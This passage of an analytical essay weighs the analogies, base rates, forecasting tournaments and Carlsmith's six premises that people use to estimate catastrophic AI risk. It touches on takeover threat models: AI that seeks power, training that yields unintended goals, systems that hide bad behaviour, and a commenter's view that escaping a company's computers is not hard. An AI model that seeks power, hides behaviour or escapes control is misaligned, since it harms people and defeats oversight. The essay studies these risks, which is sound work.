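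The electricity precedent is least useful for judging danger. Factories gained slowly from electricity because they had to reorganize, but a criminal who wants to write malware can use a new model on the day it comes out. AI companies can also use their own models for research long before hospitals or courts do. And electric motors, like warheads, have no goals, so a century of safe use is no evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. Separately from the electricity analogy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can monitor AI systems and limit what they are allowed to do, and that argument has to be judged on evidence about AI.

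*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes five tests for whether AI still fits the pattern of earlier technologies:

- Do simple trends still predict how well models perform?
- Do AI systems improve themselves without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm?
- Do chips, energy and data still limit progress?
- Do schools, courts and labor markets adapt within years, or does change overwhelm them within months?

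These questions are useful because their answers could count against either side. The paper's claim that history contains no true singularity, a change so abrupt that existing institutions can't cope, is less useful. Its examples, from the invention of writing to the internet, are all changes that civilization survived, so they can't show that it would survive every change.

### The limits of a few famous cases

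Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and Vermeer's four technologies cover only four of them. The history of nuclear treaties offers several explanations for what slowed the spread of nuclear technology. But nuclear technology has a "yes" in every row of his table, so this case alone can't show whether the physical materials, the high cost or the fear of war mattered most.

These well-known cases may make analogies look more dangerous, or more powerful, than they usually are. Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same way, and people tend to cite histories that ended in a striking success or failure. Few people write about analogies that worked without much trouble, such as when judges applied ordinary contract law to email.

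The deciding feature is easy to name once the outcome is known. In 1980 few American companies sold encryption abroad, and an official could reasonably have expected export controls to work. If foreign programmers had been slower to catch up, historians might now praise the controls and say they succeeded because good encryption is hard to write.

Nobody can rerun these histories with a different policy, so their lessons are uncertain. Vermeer ends his report with a line from Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". If the United States had allowed free export of strong encryption from 1976, banks and their customers might have been safer, but the NSA might have missed warnings that it caught. The agency's successes are mostly secret, so outsiders can't weigh them against any lost security. Whether the policy failed also depends on its goal. It didn't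 stop strong encryption from spreading, but it may have largely satisfied officials who wanted to delay it.

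## Can base rates or explicit models do better than a single analogy?

People who disagree about AI tend to cite different precedents, each of which is only one case. It might be better to calculate a base rate by counting how often something happened across many cases, or to build an explicit model by breaking a prediction into steps and estimating each one separately. Both methods still depend on comparisons, but they make it easier to see how much the prediction depends on each comparison.

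### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett listed ten comparisons that people had used to explain AI risk, including an alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thought these comparisons established almost nothing about how real AI systems would behave, but left listeners feeling that they had a model of that behavior. He also complained that people often choose a comparison for the picture it evokes. For example, Ajeya Cotra had repeated on the 80,000 Hours podcast the idea that training an AI is like raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear off your face when grown. Barnett asked why a golden retriever wouldn't be an equally good comparison.

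He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows that early good behavior doesn't guarantee good behavior later. It can't show how likely the bad outcome is, because that depends on why chimpanzees and dogs turn out differently. People have spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be easy to live with, and nobody has done that with chimpanzees. AI companies also select models that people like, which supports the comparison with a retriever. But breeders see over many generations which dogs bite, and no dog is clever enough to behave well only until the breeder has decided which dogs to breed.

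Barnett wanted people to replace such comparisons with direct arguments about AI. He thought anyone using past cases as evidence should search for every relevant example instead of picking the ones that suit them. He expected companies to train AI systems on human writing, test them and select them for roles in society, and he thought progress would probably be gradual. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends.

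One commenter replied that extrapolation is also reasoning by comparison, since it treats the future as similar to the recent past, and that Barnett had offered no explicit model or concrete predictions. This is fair, although Barnett had said he was giving a picture, not an argument. A trend in AI has an advantage over an analogy with chimpanzees because it consists of measurements of AI, but it stops being a good guide if later systems work differently from the ones measured.

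Another commenter suggested pairing every analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI lies between the two. Comparing the chimpanzee with the retriever, for example, raises the question of how well selection for good behavior works, which researchers can study. But the rival has to be one that the other side would choose. Cotra and her host had also discussed a comparison with Google Maps, which Barnett thought few intelligent optimists would defend.

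### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Barnett's other example of a selectively chosen analogy was the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but people don't usually care about spreading their genes as such. They enjoy sex and sugar, and they use contraception. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, infers that training an AI toward one goal may produce an AI that pursues another, and that the difference will become obvious as its abilities grow.

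The researcher Quintin Pope objects to the analogy with evolution, arguing that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like one trained system moved to a new environment. Each person learns throughout life, starting at birth, and someone who loves ice cream today grew up in a world with ice cream. Barnett asks why people don't compare AI training with learning within a lifetime rather than with evolution.

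| | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What does the training | Natural selection | Rewards and experience |
| What it changes | Genes, which shape the brain indirectly | The brain itself |
| A typical result | People who use contraception | Children who grow up to care about their families |
| What one might infer about AI | Training for a goal can produce a system that pursues another | Training can instill the values it rewards |

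AI training adjusts the numbers inside a model directly, so in that respect it is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. This difference weakens the argument from evolution that AI will probably end up with the wrong goals. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, since evolution did that at least once. The comparison with lifetime learning isn't entirely reassuring either, because children learn to hide what their parents would punish. We can't estimate how often AI training goes wrong from either comparison, but we can measure it through experiments on AI models, at least for the models that exist.

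### One percent or 57 percent

Barnett's advice to search for every relevant example assumes that people know which examples are relevant. The rule of succession shows how much an estimate can depend on that choice. If something happened in s of n past cases, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. The added numbers keep the estimate above zero even if the thing has never happened.

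The counts in this table are invented:

| Reference class | Cases | Bad outcomes | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important new technologies | 100 | 0 disasters | 1/102, about 1% |
| Meetings with a more capable group | 5 | 3 displacements | 4/7, about 57% |

The arithmetic is right in both rows, and AI arguably belongs in both classes, since it is a new technology and may become something like a more capable group. Someone could average the two estimates, but the result depends almost entirely on the weights. The average is about 4 percent if the second class gets a weight of 5 percent, and about 12 percent if it gets 20 percent. Choosing a weight requires judging whether AI will act more like a tool or more like a competitor, which was the original disagreement.

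The number of cases also depends partly on how technologies are counted. History may contain 100 important technologies if the computer counts as one, or thousands if it counts as fifty. With no disasters in 1,000 cases, the estimate falls to 0.1 percent. For human extinction, the record also had to be zero, because nobody would be left to keep a record if it had happened.

The second row has problems of its own. Displacement isn't the same as extinction, and the more capable group didn't always win through its abilities. For example, diseases from Europe killed a large share of the people of the Americas, but a computer program can't infect people as the colonists did. A base rate combines the effects of every mechanism in the past cases, so people still need to know which of those mechanisms also apply to AI.

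### How often do technologies jump?

Base rates are more useful when people agree on the reference class and can count the outcomes. The research group AI Impacts investigated how often technologies improve suddenly, which affects how much warning people might get before AI becomes dangerous. It examined 37 trends, such as ship size and explosive power, and called a jump large if one event brought at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate.

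In 2020 AI Impacts reported ten events that clearly caused large jumps, in about a third of the trends it studied. They included the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The first nuclear weapons delivered roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. They didn't clearly improve explosive power per dollar, so whether a technology jumps can depend on what people measure.

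The trends AI Impacts studied each had, on average, about one large jump per thousand years. That suggests a single measure of AI progress has about a 1 percent chance of a large jump in a given decade. The rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps.

This is good evidence against assuming that one discovery will turn ordinary AI into superintelligence overnight, but much weaker evidence against rapid progress. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will speed up its own development, but along a continuous curve that becomes very steep. A steep curve could leave governments with almost as little time as a jump would.

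### What superforecasters and AI experts predicted

There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate a base rate, so researchers have asked people for estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI or another threat, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events.

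These are the median answers the institute reported from the AI forecasts. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

One argument for low estimates was that millions of people live in remote places and would be difficult to reach. Participants arguing for higher estimates said that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once.

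Both groups wrote out their reasons, and the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive ones, but according to its announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would check their long-range answers for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other participants' forecasts would be.

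The estimates also depend on who took part and how the institute asked for them. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI a leading danger. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter for an estimate below 1 percent.

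### Who underestimated AI progress?

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. One of those results was an AI reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

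Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts covering the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

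Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment and economic output by now.

Underestimating AI progress doesn't necessarily make the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction wrong. After the tournament, the institute asked many of the participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Correcting the superforecasters' view of how fast AI will arrive would therefore still leave their estimate at a sixth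 of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after such an AI exists, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about that. A superforecaster who had missed so much progress might reasonably wonder whether they had also underestimated what a powerful AI could do. That would be a reason to raise the estimate further, but it doesn't show by how much.

Accuracy on the short-range questions also had no clear relation to people's views on extinction. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions with known answers. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters' caution made them more accurate there. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. That formula would have predicted benchmark scores well, but it can't be applied to extinction because there is no trend to extend.

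Experts who know about the recent progress haven't all become alarmed. The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys use a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on the panel expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later question to the panel, about AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2022 the tournament's AI experts had given 0.35 and 5 percent for a similar question. These were different groups of people, so the numbers don't show that anyone became less worried.

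AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. Neither AI nor human forecasters have past human extinctions to learn from.

### The dispute over "AI is different"

People who fear an AI catastrophe often answer base rates by saying that AI is different from everything in the reference class. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that this answer can be used to dismiss any precedent. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone points out that a chip shortage limits how fast AI can improve itself, the reply is that a smarter system would find a way around it. No observation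 of present AI can count against such claims, because they concern a future system that people can always imagine as more powerful. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts give estimates as far apart as 1 and 50 percent.

AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what caused well-documented events, such as the end of slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. In a comment on *But AI is Different*, Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied that this problem applies equally to people who say AI is relevantly the same as past technologies. Luci is right. Putting AI into a reference class takes as much justification as taking it out of one, as the two invented counts also show.

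Those who argue that AI is different name particular differences. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes electricity as a reference class because earlier technologies helped people think or act, while AI can do the thinking itself. The AI Futures Project's claims are easier to check. It says AI spreads quickly because people can use it without waiting for their institutions, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's use of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, as evidence that AI learns slowly in the real world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how much data current systems need, which could change.

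A claimed difference is worth taking seriously if it is a critical one and people can say what they would expect to observe.

| Claimed difference | Precedent it would weaken | What people could check |
|---|---|---|
| People can adopt AI without rebuilding their workplaces | Factories gained slowly from electricity | How much work people do with AI, and whether output rises |
| Future AI will learn from far fewer examples | Self-driving cars took decades | How much data a new model needs to learn a new skill |
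| AI can do the research that improves AI | People had to design each better machine | Whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research |
| Superintelligence could get around any obstacle | All of them | Nothing, until such a system exists |

AgentMa's criticism is correct for the last row but not for the others. AgentMa also says that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, but *AI 2027*, which assumes that AI is very different, has done fairly well so far. Todd reports that, by the AI Futures Project's own count, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. This supports the scenario's claims about the speed of progress, but not its later chapters, in which AI becomes uncontrollable.

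The claim in the last row may be true even though nobody can check it yet, and people can still argue about how much intelligence would achieve in a particular case. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak* thinks the real dispute is over how far intelligence translates into the ability to get things done. The commenter finds it unclear whether AI could overcome the practical difficulties of a biological attack, but thinks that persuading people or escaping from a company's computers is clearly not that hard. Splitting the claim this way lets readers accept one part and doubt another.

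### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the whole argument for an AI catastrophe this way in a 2021 report. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column lists comparisons that could bear on each premise.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Relevant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | Trends in earlier AI models |
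| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Races between companies or countries |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% | Evolution, learning within a lifetime |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Accidents with other technologies |
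| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | Meetings with more capable groups, restraints on companies |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Few, since this is mostly a question of values |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

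A reader can now calculate how much an analogy would change the result. If the comparison with arms races made someone certain of the second premise, the total would rise only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, because an arms race isn't evidence about whether AI would seek power. If the comparison with evolution raised the probability of the third premise from 40 to 60 percent, the total would be 7.7 percent. If the comparison with learning within a lifetime lowered it to 20 percent, the total would be 2.6 percent. The five checks are also easier to apply to one premise than to a general claim that AI is dangerous.

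Multiplying probabilities also corrects the common mistake of judging a story more likely because it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. A vivid story about AI can seem probable for the same reason, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps shows how much each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story.

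### When splitting misleads

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks splitting a forecast into stages often goes wrong in the other direction, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2 percent, and Trump won the nomination.

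People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so multiplying the probabilities of many steps can underestimate the chance of the conclusion. If six steps each have a true probability of 90 percent, the conclusion has a probability of 53 percent, but someone who cautiously gives each step 70 percent will get 12 percent. People also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and an AI that has deliberately done a trillion dollars of damage is probably harder to stop than one that has done none.

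A list of premises also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's premises leave out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI as a weapon, so his 5 percent isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

The result can even depend on which outcome someone splits into steps. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong, but someone could instead list six things that have to go right, such as developers noticing dangerous behavior and governments reacting in time. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all six go right is 53 percent, which leaves a 47 percent chance that at least one fails.

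The experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report used roughly the same premises, but their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. An explicit model therefore does little by itself to settle how large the risk is, but it let the reviewers compare their answers premise by premise and see where they disagreed.

A precise-looking total can also hide how its inputs were chosen. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the probability of an AI catastrophe from several factors. With inputs of 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, its model gives 0.38 percent, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction. This match is not evidence for either number, because the inputs, which the paper calls rough guesses, were chosen to fit existing estimates.

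One way to catch these errors is to list the conditions for catastrophe and, separately, the conditions for a good outcome, and to estimate the overall probability of each outcome directly before multiplying the probabilities in its list. If the first list gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 53 percent chance of a good outcome, 42 percent is left over. Either some of the numbers are wrong, or the remainder belongs to outcomes that are neither good nor catastrophic.
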